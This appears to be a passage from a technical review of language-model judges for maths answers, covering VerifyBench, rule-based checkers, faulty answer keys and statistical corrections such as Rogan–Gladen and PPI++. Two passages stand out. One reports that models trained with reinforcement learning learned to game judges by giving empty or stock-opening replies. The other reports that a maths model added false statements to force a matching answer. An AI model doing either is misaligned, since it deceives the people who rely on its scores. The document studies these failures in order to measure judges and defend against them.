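| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 55 | 64 | 43 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45 | 30 | 22 | 29 |

A reference solution usually helped, but the models still located at most half of the errors in MATH solutions. One reason is that the reference may use a different method or different steps. When the models first rewrote the reference to follow the incorrect solution as closely as possible, most of them did better, and Llama-3.1-405B rose from 40% to 48% on MATH. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained to solve problems, got worse on the school problems. In its rewrites, it often kept the original error and added false statements later to make the final answer match.

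Finding the first wrong step is harder than deciding whether an answer is wrong. All of these solutions were wrong, and a judge with the reference could have rejected them by comparing final answers. The results matter more for a judge without a reference, which may have only the steps to check.

Judges' accuracy also depends on who wrote the solution, and human solutions seem to be the hardest to judge. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave four judges a reference solution and a marking scheme and had them mark 224 exam answers by high-school students, then 224 answers to the same problems by language models playing students. Gemini 3 Pro was at least two marks off the expert's score on 29% of the students' answers and 13% of the models' answers. For GPT-5.2 the figures were 41% and 27%. A second human marker, who rescored 50 of the students' answers, was never off by two marks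 or more.

Mao and colleagues examined Gemini 3 Pro's 64 large disagreements on students' answers. The most common type was giving partial credit where the marking scheme allowed none, followed by overlooking gaps in the logic. They argue that students' errors are more varied than models' errors and harder for a language model to predict. The mix of scores could also contribute, since half-right answers are harder to mark than fully right ones. Either way, a judge that does well on models' answers may do much worse on students' homework. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) addresses the shortage of suitable test material by having models revise solutions repeatedly until they contain flaws like those people make.

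### Is checking easier than solving?

Much of the case for model judges rests on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes this as the usual finding in the literature, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes several reasons for it. A person may recognise a name they could not recall, or a great painting they could not have painted. In computing, some solutions are hard to find but quick to check. The standard example is the prime factors of a large number, which can take enormous effort to find but can be checked by multiplying them together.

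Only some maths answers can be checked directly, as a factorisation can. If the problem is to solve an equation for x, the judge can substitute the answer and see whether it works. For the remainder of 7¹⁰⁰ or Alice and Bob's bags, the judge has to solve the problem or follow the steps in the reply. Following the steps still takes less effort than working them out. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o used an average of 193 tokens to judge each answer by Qwen3-4B, compared with 482 to solve each problem itself.

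Pandit and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judge their own solutions. On nearly all problems, the models judged a larger share of steps accurately than they had got right when solving. They conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving.

However, this comparison sets a very low bar, because a judge that accepts every step would score exactly the model's share of correct steps. As with whole answers, any judge that catches more wrong steps than it rejects correct ones will beat that score. Over the whole benchmark, 58% of the steps are correct. Llama-3.3-70B detects only one wrong step in ten but judges 61% of all steps correctly, so by this standard checking is easier than solving even for a very weak judge.

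The opposing view is that a judge can only be as good as its own mathematics. For *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues collected human verdicts on models' answers, partly on business questions such as how to account for a stake in another company. According to Zhou and colleagues, the paper found that a judge's performance depended considerably on whether it could answer the question itself. This could be partly because errors are subtler on the questions a judge can't answer. But the bags problem shows how a judge's own wrong answer can lead directly to a false alarm.

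If judging depended only on solving ability, a judge would do at least as well as a procedure that solves the problem without looking at the reply, then accepts the reply only if the final answers match. This procedure would accept correct answers as often as it solves the problem, and it would detect wrong answers at least that often, because a right answer never matches a wrong one. The judge's balanced accuracy would therefore be at least as high as its solve rate.

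Some judges do worse than they would by solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. On problems of medium difficulty, Qwen3-32B solves about 80% but has a balanced accuracy of about 75%. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solve nearly everything, so both should score close to 100%, yet one is about ten points behind the other. These figures are approximate, but they suggest that reading another model's solution can make a judge worse, because it follows the argument instead of doing the mathematics. On hard problems, however, checking the steps probably helps. Qwen2.5-72B solves about 40% of them, so comparing answers would give it a balanced accuracy of at most 70%, even if none of its own wrong answers matched the reply, and it actually scores about 70%.

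Srivatsa and colleagues also found that solving a problem correlated only weakly (below 0.2) with locating the error in someone else's solution. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* cites a software engineering study in which models were better at writing the rules that decide whether a program's output is right than at telling which of those rules were correct.

The evidence partly supports both views. A judge that can solve a problem is able to give a good verdict on it, but many judges fail to use that ability. The gains Naik and colleagues got from better prompts suggest that some of this lost accuracy can be recovered. Strong models now solve almost all problems like those in MATH, so for these problems, having the judge work out its own answer and compare is likely to work better than any warning about topics.

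### Judging solutions by their usefulness

On research problems that no model can solve reliably, a judge has no trustworthy answer of its own to compare with. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes giving a model the problem and a candidate solution as a worked example, then having it attempt closely related problems whose answers are available. The candidate's score is the share of these attempts that succeed. A sound solution should contain a method that also works on the related problems, while a wrong one should help less or mislead the model.

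They tested the idea on 70 problems written by university mathematicians, together with 122 variants. Each original problem had nine solutions written by language models, four correct and five wrong. The table compares the new score with ratings from 1 to 10 by the same models acting as ordinary judges. Both methods used 64 runs per solution. The first pair of columns shows how often the top-ranked solution was correct, which would be 44% by chance. The second pair shows the probability that a correct solution outranks a wrong one, which would be 50% by chance.

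| Model | Top-ranked correct, judge | Top-ranked correct, usefulness | Correct outranks wrong, judge | Correct outranks wrong, usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67% | 76% | 71% | 80% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72% | 75% | 69% | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | 63% | 73% | 69% | 71% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61% | 76% | 66% | 76% |

The ordinary judges could still partly distinguish correct from wrong solutions to problems they almost never solved, which is further evidence that checking doesn't depend entirely on solving. But the gap between their ratings for correct and wrong solutions shrank sharply as the problems got harder, while the usefulness scores held up. Son and colleagues also examined 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B rated above average as a judge but that scored below average on usefulness. In 71% of them, the solution left out steps needed to reconstruct the argument. A judge may fill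 in the missing steps automatically, whereas a model trying to reuse the method gets stuck.

The method still needs reference answers, but for related problems instead of the one being judged. For the main test, mathematicians wrote and solved these related problems, which cost about $600 per set. Problems that a program or a model generated also worked, although their labels came from other models instead of experts. The method ranks solutions against each other, so labelling a single answer "correct" or "wrong" would require a cutoff.

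Usefulness scores work only if the related problems are hard enough for the example to make a difference. On a set of competition problems, the solution that GPT-OSS-20B ranked highest was correct 94% of the time when it acted as an ordinary judge and 86% when it used usefulness scores. For the 7¹⁰⁰ problem, a related question might be the remainder of 7²⁰³ on division by 25. A strong model would get this right after reading either the correct solution or the wrong one, whose answer is 24, so both would receive the same score.

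## Grading against a reference answer, and how reliable the reference is

With the reference answer in its prompt, a judge can compare two answers instead of solving the problem. Yan and colleagues instruct their judge to compare only the final results, ignore mistakes in the working, and not check the answer for itself. They also tell it to overlook differences in units, rounding and notation if the two answers are equivalent.

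The hard part is then recognising when two expressions are equivalent. The judge also depends on the reference being correct. If the answer key for the 7¹⁰⁰ problem wrongly gave 24 instead of 1, a judge that followed this prompt perfectly would accept 24, the carried-over remainder, and reject every correct reply.

### How well judges compare answers

Yan and colleagues built the VerifyBench benchmark to measure this skill. They collected problems with reference answers from 41 sources and had 22 models answer 8,000 of them. Llama-3.3-70B provisionally labelled each response correct or wrong. At least two annotators then checked each of four responses per problem, two with each label, and a doctoral student settled disagreements. The finished set has 1,000 problems, each with one correct and one wrong response. A quarter of the answers are numbers, a quarter are mathematical expressions,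 and the rest are multiple-choice options and short texts. Just over half of the responses are to maths problems, and the others are to logic or general reasoning questions.

Yan and colleagues also made a harder set. They had five judges mark about 1.45 million responses and kept only those on which the judges split three to two. After human labelling, 1,000 responses remained, of which 709 were wrong. The table gives accuracy in per cent, including a test on the standard set in which the judges did not see the reference.

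| Grader | Standard set | Disputed cases | Standard set, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.85 | 87.9 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.80 | 71.8 | 78.90 |
| GPT-4o | 93.15 | 72.6 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.35 | 62.4 | 77.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.00 | 72.4 | 74.40 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.25 | 54.7 | 75.00 |
| math-verify (a program) | 66.95 | 76.0 | – |
| Always "wrong" | 50.00 | 70.9 | 50.00 |

Removing the reference answer raised Qwen3-32B's error rate from about 4% to 21%. The reference mattered more than the judge's size. Qwen3-4B scored 92% with it, while the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored only 80% without it. Llama-3.3-70B gained just eight points from the reference, so some fairly large models are poor at comparing answers too.

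On the disputed cases, GPT-4o did barely better than a judge that rejects every answer. The low scores of three judges in the table, Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, are partly a result of how Yan and colleagues chose the cases. These three were among the five judges whose disagreements defined the set. Only two or three of the five could be right about any case, so their average accuracy on the verdicts used for selection could not exceed 60%. gpt-oss-120b was not one of the five, so its 87.9% is easier to interpret.

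Judges had the most trouble with equations, formulas, lists of values and longer texts. GPT-4o's accuracy was 97% on whole numbers but only 78% on equations, where even Qwen3-32B's fell to 87.5%. Yan and colleagues found that judges often rejected a list because its values were in a different order, or an expression because it wasn't simplified. For instance, a judge might reject 2x + 2y = 4 when the reference answer is x + y = 2, although both equations describe the same line.

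Some of the remaining "errors" may be mistakes by the annotators. Yan and colleagues print four cases they count as errors by a gpt-oss judge. In one, the task is to find the possible eccentricities e of a hyperbola. The reference answer is e ≥ (1+√5)/2 and the response is e ≥ √((3+√5)/2). Squaring (1+√5)/2 gives (6+2√5)/4, or (3+√5)/2, so the two answers are the same. The judge did this calculation and accepted the response, but the annotators labelled it incorrect.

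One example can't show how common such labels are. Still, gpt-oss-120b disagrees with only 83 of the 2,000 labels, so even 20 mistaken labels would account for a large share of its apparent errors. On the standard set, but not the disputed set, the annotators could also see Llama-3.3-70B's provisional labels, which may have made them more likely to leave a mistake uncorrected.

### Programs and model judges

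Rule-based programs are the main alternative to model judges when a reference answer is available. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular ones on responses to problems from four maths training sets. GPT-4o supplied the labels for scoring the programs by comparing each response with the reference answer, and its labels agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on the most difficult set. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the problems that only strong models can solve, which have complicated answers.

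Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, give examples of correct answers that such programs reject. In one, the reference answer is −4n**i**, with the imaginary unit in upright type, and the response is −4in. A symbolic program typically converts both to algebraic expressions and checks whether their difference simplifies to zero. Upright letters need an extra formatting command in LaTeX. If the program reads the upright **i** as an ordinary variable and the plain i as the imaginary unit, the difference is 4n(i − **i**), which does not simplify to zero, so the program rejects the response. In another example, the two answers are the same infinite product, but one numbers its factors with n and the other with m.

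Better settings can prevent many of these failures. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Xin (2026) that ran four configurations of common checkers on the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them.

Programs sometimes accept wrong answers too. The same audit found a checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger, which is what a relative tolerance of one in 10,000 would do. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 200 cases in which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference, with each accepting the answer in half of them. Two people labelled each case, and the researchers dropped those without a clear shared verdict. In the remaining 168 cases, o3 was right 94% of the time.

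These figures imply that math-verify wrongly accepted at least 83 answers. The annotators judged 93 of the 168 answers not equivalent to the reference, and o3 was wrong only ten times in total, so it rejected at least 83 of the 93. The two graders disagreed on every answer, so math-verify accepted those 83. Because the researchers chose equal numbers of each kind of disagreement, the count can't be used to estimate how often math-verify makes such mistakes. It does show that a program's acceptance is less reliable for answers like matrices and piecewise functions than Huang and colleagues' 99% would suggest.

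Model judges accept wrong answers more often than they reject correct ones. In a comparison on 500 MATH problems that Gupta and Joshi take from Cai and colleagues (2026), a program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Stronger judges do much better. On the standard VerifyBench set, gpt-oss-120b made 83 errors, and even if all of them were wrong answers it accepted, that would be only 8.3% of the wrong answers.

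*Hybrid Reinforcement* compares graders on 750 responses to 250 maths problems whose answers are especially hard to check. The reward model in the table scores each response without seeing the reference answer, and whether a response counts as correct depends on a cutoff the user chooses.

| Grader | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers detected |
|---|---|---|
| Program: math_reward | 10.1% | 99.7% |
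| Program: math_verify, verl version | 68.4% | 100% |
| Program: Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Trained model judge: general-verifier | 49.5% | 93.7% |
| Reward model, lowest cutoff | 91.7% | 53.6% |
| Reward model, highest cutoff | 62.4% | 81.9% |

The best program did better than the trained judge on both measures. This is surprising because, in Huang and colleagues' tests, the same judge accepted 86% of the correct answers that another program had rejected. A grader's performance on one set of answers can evidently be a poor predictor of its performance on another.

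Model judges also sometimes accept a response that is only a single symbol or a stock opening such as "Thought Process:", according to work by Zhao and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi report. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted such responses 80.6% of the time and GPT-4o 14.6%. Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal this weakness, and it matters little for marking a benchmark, because models rarely give answers like these unprompted. In reinforcement learning, however, a model can learn to give them because they earn a reward. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a judge and made it more accurate on their labelled answers, but the model they trained with it learned to exploit the judge.

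The program's acceptances are mostly reliable, so a sensible compromise is to run it first and ask a model only about the answers it rejects. In Huang and colleagues' tests, this combination accepted about three percentage points more of the correct answers than the program alone, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were correct. A 7-billion-parameter model trained using the combination had an average benchmark score of 57.3%, compared with 55.0% using the program alone, but training took about a quarter longer.

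### When a judge disagrees with the reference

A judge may ignore the reference answer in its prompt. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones. They asked 13 judges to grade two answers to each question, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. A judge that followed its instructions would accept only the answer matching the replacement. The table gives accuracy in per cent on science exam questions, where each replacement was a random answer of the same general type.

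| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, standard version | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 |

With a replaced reference, a judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, and one that relied entirely on its own knowledge would score zero. Most errors came from rejecting the answer that matched the replacement. But Llama-3.3-70B scored 36.2%, which is too low for this to be the only cause, so it must also have accepted the original answer at least 28% of the time, even though that answer didn't match the reference.

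When Lee and colleagues used a judge's own wrong answer as the replacement, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared, so the judges were able to follow a wrong reference when it matched their own answer. Wrong but plausible replacements also reduced accuracy less, and GPT-4o still scored 77.1% with them. Firmer instructions cut GPT-4o's loss on the random replacements from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.

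None of the questions were about maths, so it is unclear how far these results carry over. Judges were most likely to override the reference answer on stable, well-known facts, and a model is unlikely to have memorised the remainder of 7¹⁰⁰ as it has the boiling point of water. It could still work out its own answer and use that instead of the key. This can cause false alarms when the key is right, and a mathematically correct verdict may count as an error when the key is wrong.

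Both problems are easier to manage if the judge compares the response with the reference as instructed, then flags in a separate reply any reference that seems wrong. People could review the flagged references, and the flags would not affect the marks in the meantime.

### Where reference labels come from

The labels used to score a judge usually come from a program or model that compares each response with an answer key. The key may come from a competition, a textbook or the benchmark's writers. A label can therefore be wrong because of an error in the key or in the comparison. The labels behind Fu and colleagues' pattern accuracies depend on MATH's answer key.

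Human annotators can check the comparison or read the whole solution. They are usually the best available standard, but they sometimes disagree. Aggarwal and colleagues dropped 32 of their 200 test cases because the two annotators disagreed or at least one was unsure. These comparisons were unusually difficult, since a program and a strong model had already disagreed about them. Dropping the 32 cases made the labels more reliable but probably also made the test easier for o3.

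New problems have no published reference answers, so Fu and colleagues obtained answers to their 200 generated problems from DeepSeek-R1, o3 and GPT-5, checked whether the three models agreed, and validated the reference answers by hand. All three models are much stronger than Llama-3.3-70B, so most of the reference answers are probably right. But Fu and colleagues don't report how often the models agreed or how many reference answers needed correcting.

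Agreement between models is strong evidence that an answer is correct when their mistakes are unrelated, but much weaker evidence when they tend to make the same ones. Suppose three models each get 10% of problems wrong. If their errors are independent, all three will be right on about 73% of problems and all wrong on 0.1%, so at most about one unanimous answer in 700 would be wrong.

Now suppose that half of each model's errors come from the same traps, so that all three give the same wrong answer to 5% of the problems. All three are right on about 81% of problems, and about 6% of their unanimous answers are wrong. The models agree more often than before, on 86% of problems instead of 73%, although the keys are much worse. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't by itself show that the keys are reliable. Models seem to share many errors, since Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine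 leading judges were worth only about two independent votes. Manual validation helps most if the person solves the problem before seeing the models' answer, because a wrong solution that three models agree on may look convincing.

Repeated answers from one model are even less independent. Aggarwal and colleagues made answer keys for a large training set by having GPT-OSS-120B answer each problem eight times and keeping the most common answer if at least five attempts agreed. This removes occasional errors, but if the model makes the same error in all eight attempts, its wrong answer becomes the key with unanimous agreement.

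Even a wrong key can produce mostly correct labels. Suppose ten attempts at the 7¹⁰⁰ problem gave 24 twice and eight other wrong numbers once each. Using the most common answer, 24, as the key would mislabel two replies as "correct" but rightly label the other eight "wrong". Gupta and Joshi report such a case from Zuo and colleagues (2025), who used majority answers as keys in training. At the start, 37% of the keys were right, but 92% of the labels were.

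This protection disappears as the model becomes more consistent and repeats the same wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi describe another training run, from He and colleagues (2026), in which label accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps. The rewards kept rising, so the model appeared to be improving.

### How often the labels are wrong

Gupta and Joshi also collect error rates for reference labels. The figures in the next table come from a study of training on faulty data (Zhu and Kang, 2026), an examination of a set of programming problems (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023), the DeepSeekMath paper (Shao and colleagues, 2024) and, for one figure, *TinyV*, whose examples of rejected answers appeared earlier.

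| What was checked | Share found to be faulty | Original study |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers to maths problems marked "wrong" | 16.4% | Zhu and Kang |
| Maths responses rejected by a checker | 38.5% | *TinyV* |
| Human labels on steps of maths solutions (PRM800K) | about 20% | Shao and colleagues |
| Reference solutions to programming problems (HumanEval) | 11% | Liu, Xia and colleagues |
| A sample of database query problems | 62% | Zhu and Kang |

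The first two rows give the share of "wrong" labels that are mistaken, which is different from the share of correct answers that a checker rejects. Suppose a program rejects 14% of correct answers, the average in Huang and colleagues, and accepts no wrong ones. If the answering model solves 77 of 100 problems, the program will mark about 34 answers wrong, and 11 of them, or 32%, will be correct. If the model solves 95, about 73% of the "wrong" labels will be mistaken. Checkers do better on sets with simple answers, but a given checker's "wrong" labels still become less reliable as the answering model improves.

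Labels based on references show the same imbalance outside maths. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people check the facts in answers to general-knowledge questions. They estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect were correct, while only about 4% of those labelled correct were wrong. Many of the mistaken labels arose because the list of accepted answers was incomplete. A model judge shown only this list tended to repeat the mistakes, while judges that also saw retrieved facts gave the wrongly rejected answers much higher scores. Maths problems usually have a single answer, so incomplete lists should be less of a problem than differences in notation.

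These errors could also affect the error patterns. Fu and colleagues' filter for consistently failed problems would not remove them, because a checker that cannot read a certain kind of answer may reject it every time. Gupta and Joshi cite another study by Xin, which found that checker failures tend to cluster on the same problems across eight attempts, although this may partly reflect how hard the problems are. HypoGeniC could then learn that the model fails on topics with awkward answers, such as intervals or matrices, when the checker is at fault.

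A judge that is good at maths would be penalised for accepting these answers, while one that followed the pattern and rejected them would appear more accurate. The simplest safeguard is to have people read a sample of the consistently failed answers before HypoGeniC learns from them. "Wrong" labels are less reliable than "correct" ones, so checking them first will find more mistakes for the same effort.

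### Right answers with bad reasoning, and proofs of the wrong statement

A label based on the final answer can be accurate without showing whether the reasoning is valid. The reply that reached 1 for 7¹⁰⁰ from a false claim about even powers of 7 gets the label "correct". As Gupta and Joshi point out, whether this is a labelling error depends on what the label should measure. The label is fine for scoring final answers, but it is a false acceptance if the aim is to reward valid reasoning. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that such cases are common on olympiad-style problems. They are especially likely when a problem has few possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, for example, a guess is right half the time.

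Machine-checked proofs close this gap. In a system such as Lean, the solution is a formal proof, and a small program called the kernel verifies every step, so a flawed argument can't pass by luck. But someone first has to translate the problem into a formal statement. If the translation is wrong, a valid proof may establish a different claim from the intended one.

The remainder problem shows how easily this can happen. To say that 7¹⁰⁰ leaves a remainder of 24 when divided by 25, someone might write in Lean that 25 divides 24 − 7¹⁰⁰. This is a reasonable translation in ordinary arithmetic, where it is false because the remainder is 1. But if the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean's subtraction gives 0 whenever the result would be negative. The statement then becomes "25 divides 0", which is true. Lean would accept a proof of it, and a label based on that proof would wrongly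 mark 24 as correct.

Such faults are not rare. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) with 4,833 findings, 398 of them proved mechanically. Some statements were true for trivial reasons, which raises a model's score, and others could not be proved at all, which lowers it. Automatic translation adds risk. In one system that translated answers into formal statements before trying to prove them, 84.5% of the accepted answers were right, so about one in six was wrong even though its formal statement had a valid proof.

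A person who knows both the problem and the formal language can compare the two statements. An easier test is to put a deliberately wrong answer into the formal statement and see whether the statement can still be proved. With the faulty statement above, Lean would accept a proof for 24, 1 and any other number below 7¹⁰⁰.

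## Validating a judge and correcting the scores it produces

Once people have checked the reference labels, they can use them to measure what share of wrong answers a judge detects and what share of correct answers it accepts. Those two rates show whether the judge is worth using and how far its reported pass rate is likely to be from the true one.

### Designing a validation study

A validation study starts with a random sample of answers from the model and problems the judge will be used on. Rates measured on another model's answers can be badly misleading. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B's detection rate was 68% on one model's answers and 17% on another's.

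People then label the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. A second model is a poor substitute for them because it may miss the same errors as the judge. Suppose 200 answers are wrong and the judge detects 34 of them, or 17%. If the second model catches those 34 but only 66 of the 166 errors that the judge missed, it labels 100 answers as wrong, and the judge appears to detect 34% of the errors.

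The set needs enough of both correct and wrong answers. A model that is right 95% of the time gives only about 25 wrong answers in 500. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem with the balanced sampling described earlier. Balanced sampling doesn't by itself distort the detection and acceptance rates, because each rate uses only one kind of answer. But choosing which answers to label by the judge's verdict does. If people label everything the judge rejected and only a few of the answers it accepted, they will find most of the detected errors and few of the misses, so the detection rate will look too high unless they weight the results.

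The validation problems should also be separate from those used to learn error patterns or tune the prompt. Holding back some answers to the same problems is not enough, because a model often repeats its mistake when it answers a problem again. The no-pattern and shuffled-pattern controls described earlier can use the same labelled validation answers.

It is better to label one or two answers to each of many problems than many answers to a few. Gupta and Joshi give a correlation of 0.53 for the clustered checker failures mentioned earlier. If a judge's errors clustered this strongly, eight answers to one problem would be worth only about 1.7 independent answers (8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.53)).

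### Fifty labels or five hundred

The next table shows how precisely a study would measure the judge from the earlier example, which detects 68% of wrong answers and accepts 90% of correct ones. The random samples have a base rate of 23%. The 95% intervals use counts rounded to whole answers and Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples.

| Labelled answers | Wrong / correct | Interval for detection | Interval for acceptance |
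|---|---|---|---|
| 50, random | 12 / 38 | 39–86% | 76–96% |
| 50, half of them wrong | 25 / 25 | 48–83% | 75–98% |
| 500, random | 115 / 385 | 59–76% | 87–93% |
| 500, half of them wrong | 250 / 250 | 62–73% | 86–93% |

With 50 random answers, the study could not distinguish a judge that misses most errors from one that catches six in seven. Even with 500, the interval for the detection rate is 17 percentage points wide, or 11 if half of the answers are wrong.

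Researchers often validate a judge on about 50 answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to judge answers to factual questions. One person labelled 50 answers per model for each of three question types, and agreed with GPT-5 on 98.0%, 99.3% and 100% of them. This is good evidence that the judge rarely errs on such answers overall, but agreement can't show how well a judge detects wrong answers when there are few of them. If only five of 50 answers were wrong and a judge caught all five, its true detection rate could still be as low as 57%.

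### What Cohen's kappa adds

Cohen's kappa is a common alternative to plain agreement. It measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For example, a judge with the 17% detection rate and an acceptance rate of 95% (a round number chosen for simplicity) might judge 2,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong.

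| | Reference label "wrong" | Reference label "correct" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge says "wrong" | 17 | 95 | 112 |
| Judge says "correct" | 83 | 1,805 | 1,888 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

The judge agrees with the reference labels on 1,822 of 2,000 answers, or 91.1%. It marks 5.6% of the answers wrong, and 5% are actually wrong, so by chance the judge and the labels would agree on "wrong" for 0.28% of the answers and on "correct" for 89.68%. Chance agreement is therefore 89.96%. Kappa is the agreement above chance (1.14 points) divided by the most there could be (10.04 points), or 0.11. The judge misses 83 of the 100 wrong answers, a problem that is easier to suspect from the low kappa than from the 91.1% agreement.

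Thakur and colleagues found the same problem in practice when they compared judges with people on trivia questions. Judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers could still give a model a score more than ten points away from the human one. They switched from kappa to Scott's pi because kappa has known theoretical problems. Scott's pi estimates chance agreement from the average of the two sets of labels instead of from each separately. When Scott's pi was above 0.80, scores were within about five points of the human ones. In the table above, kappa and Scott's pi are both 0.11.

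Neither measure can replace the two rates, because both measures change with the share of answers that are wrong. The judge that detects 68% of wrong answers and accepts 90% of correct ones has a kappa of 0.58 when 23% of the answers are wrong, 0.33 when 5% are, and 0.10 when 1% are.

### Correcting an observed pass rate

A judge's pass rate, the share of answers it labels correct, includes the correct answers it accepts and the wrong ones it misses:

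observed pass rate = true accuracy × acceptance rate + (1 − true accuracy) × miss rate

The miss rate is one minus the detection rate. Collecting the terms that contain the true accuracy gives

observed pass rate = miss rate + true accuracy × (acceptance rate − miss rate)

The bracket equals the acceptance rate plus the detection rate minus one, which is the Youden index, J. Solving for the true accuracy gives

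true accuracy = (observed pass rate − miss rate) ÷ J

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge has an acceptance rate of 0.95 and a detection rate of 0.17. The judge accepts 760 of the correct answers and 166 of the wrong ones, so the measured pass rate is 92.6%. J is 0.12, and the correction gives (0.926 − 0.83) ÷ 0.12 = 0.80, the true accuracy.

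The correction removes the bias, but dividing by 0.12 makes any sampling error in the pass rate about eight times as large. With 1,000 answers, the observed 92.6% has a margin of error of ±1.6 points, and the corrected 80% has a margin of ±13.5 points, even if the judge's two rates are known exactly. The error grows this much because the observed pass rate barely changes with true accuracy. If the model's accuracy improved from 80% to 90%, the observed pass rate would rise by only 1.2 points.

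The formula can also give an impossible result. If the same judge passed 80% of the new answers, the estimated accuracy would be −25%, which would be a sign that the validation study's rates don't apply to those answers.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend this estimator in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the two rates. They simulated a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and detects 70% of wrong ones. Its raw pass rate was too high for models with an accuracy below 75% and too low for better ones. Intervals based on the raw rate almost never contained the true value, while the corrected ones did so about 95% of the time. For the judge with a J of 0.12, the raw pass rate is too high for any model with an accuracy below 94%.

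They also work out how to divide the labelling between correct and wrong answers. For the 68% and 90% judge, labelling roughly one wrong answer for every two correct ones gives the most precise estimate of the pass rate. An accurate model produces mostly correct answers, so an error in the acceptance rate affects the result more. A study meant to measure the detection rate needs more wrong answers.

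### When the labels are better used directly

Instead of using a judge, people could label a random sample of the new answers and report the share that are correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculated when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate from the same number of labels, assuming that it can mark unlimited answers at no cost. According to their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers must be more than about 85% accurate if the tested model's accuracy is 50%, 89% if it is 80%, and 96% if it is 95%.

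None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons. Some judges of maths would also pass the test. GPT-5 detected 94% of the wrong olympiad solutions in Pandit and colleagues' benchmark and accepted 86% of the correct ones, which is good enough to pass given that 21% of those solutions were correct.

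Prediction-powered inference uses both sources. It starts from the labelled answers and uses the judge only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

estimate = accuracy on labelled answers + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate on labelled answers)

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 77%, but by chance 80% of the labelled answers are correct. The judge that detects 68% of wrong answers and accepts 90% of correct ones would pass about 78.4% of the labelled answers and 76.7% of the others. This gap suggests that the labelled sample has a slightly too high share of correct answers. The original method subtracts the whole gap from the 80% estimate (λ = 1). The later version, PPI++, chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Here λ is about 0.57, which lowers the estimate from 80% to 79%. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate approaches the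 one from the human labels alone.

The next table compares the three methods' 95% margins of error, in percentage points, with 500 randomly chosen labelled answers and a very large number that only the judge has marked. The margins are calculated from the standard variance formulas.

| Judge and true accuracy | Labels only | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 17%, accepts 95%; accuracy 80% | ±3.5 | ±19 | ±3.4 |
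| Detects 68%, accepts 90%; accuracy 77% | ±3.7 | ±5.2 | ±3.0 |

With the first judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a far worse estimate than ignoring the judge, and PPI++ is barely better than ignoring it. With the second judge, PPI++ makes 500 labels as useful as about 750 would be without the judge, but Rogan–Gladen is still worse than ignoring the judge. These results agree with *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples.

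Rogan–Gladen has the advantage of allowing the labelled set to have a different base rate from the new answers. Prediction-powered inference needs a representative sample. If half of the labelled answers were deliberately wrong, its original version would estimate the first model's accuracy at about 54% instead of 80%. A balanced validation set therefore suits Rogan–Gladen but would need reweighting for prediction-powered inference.

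### Comparing two models

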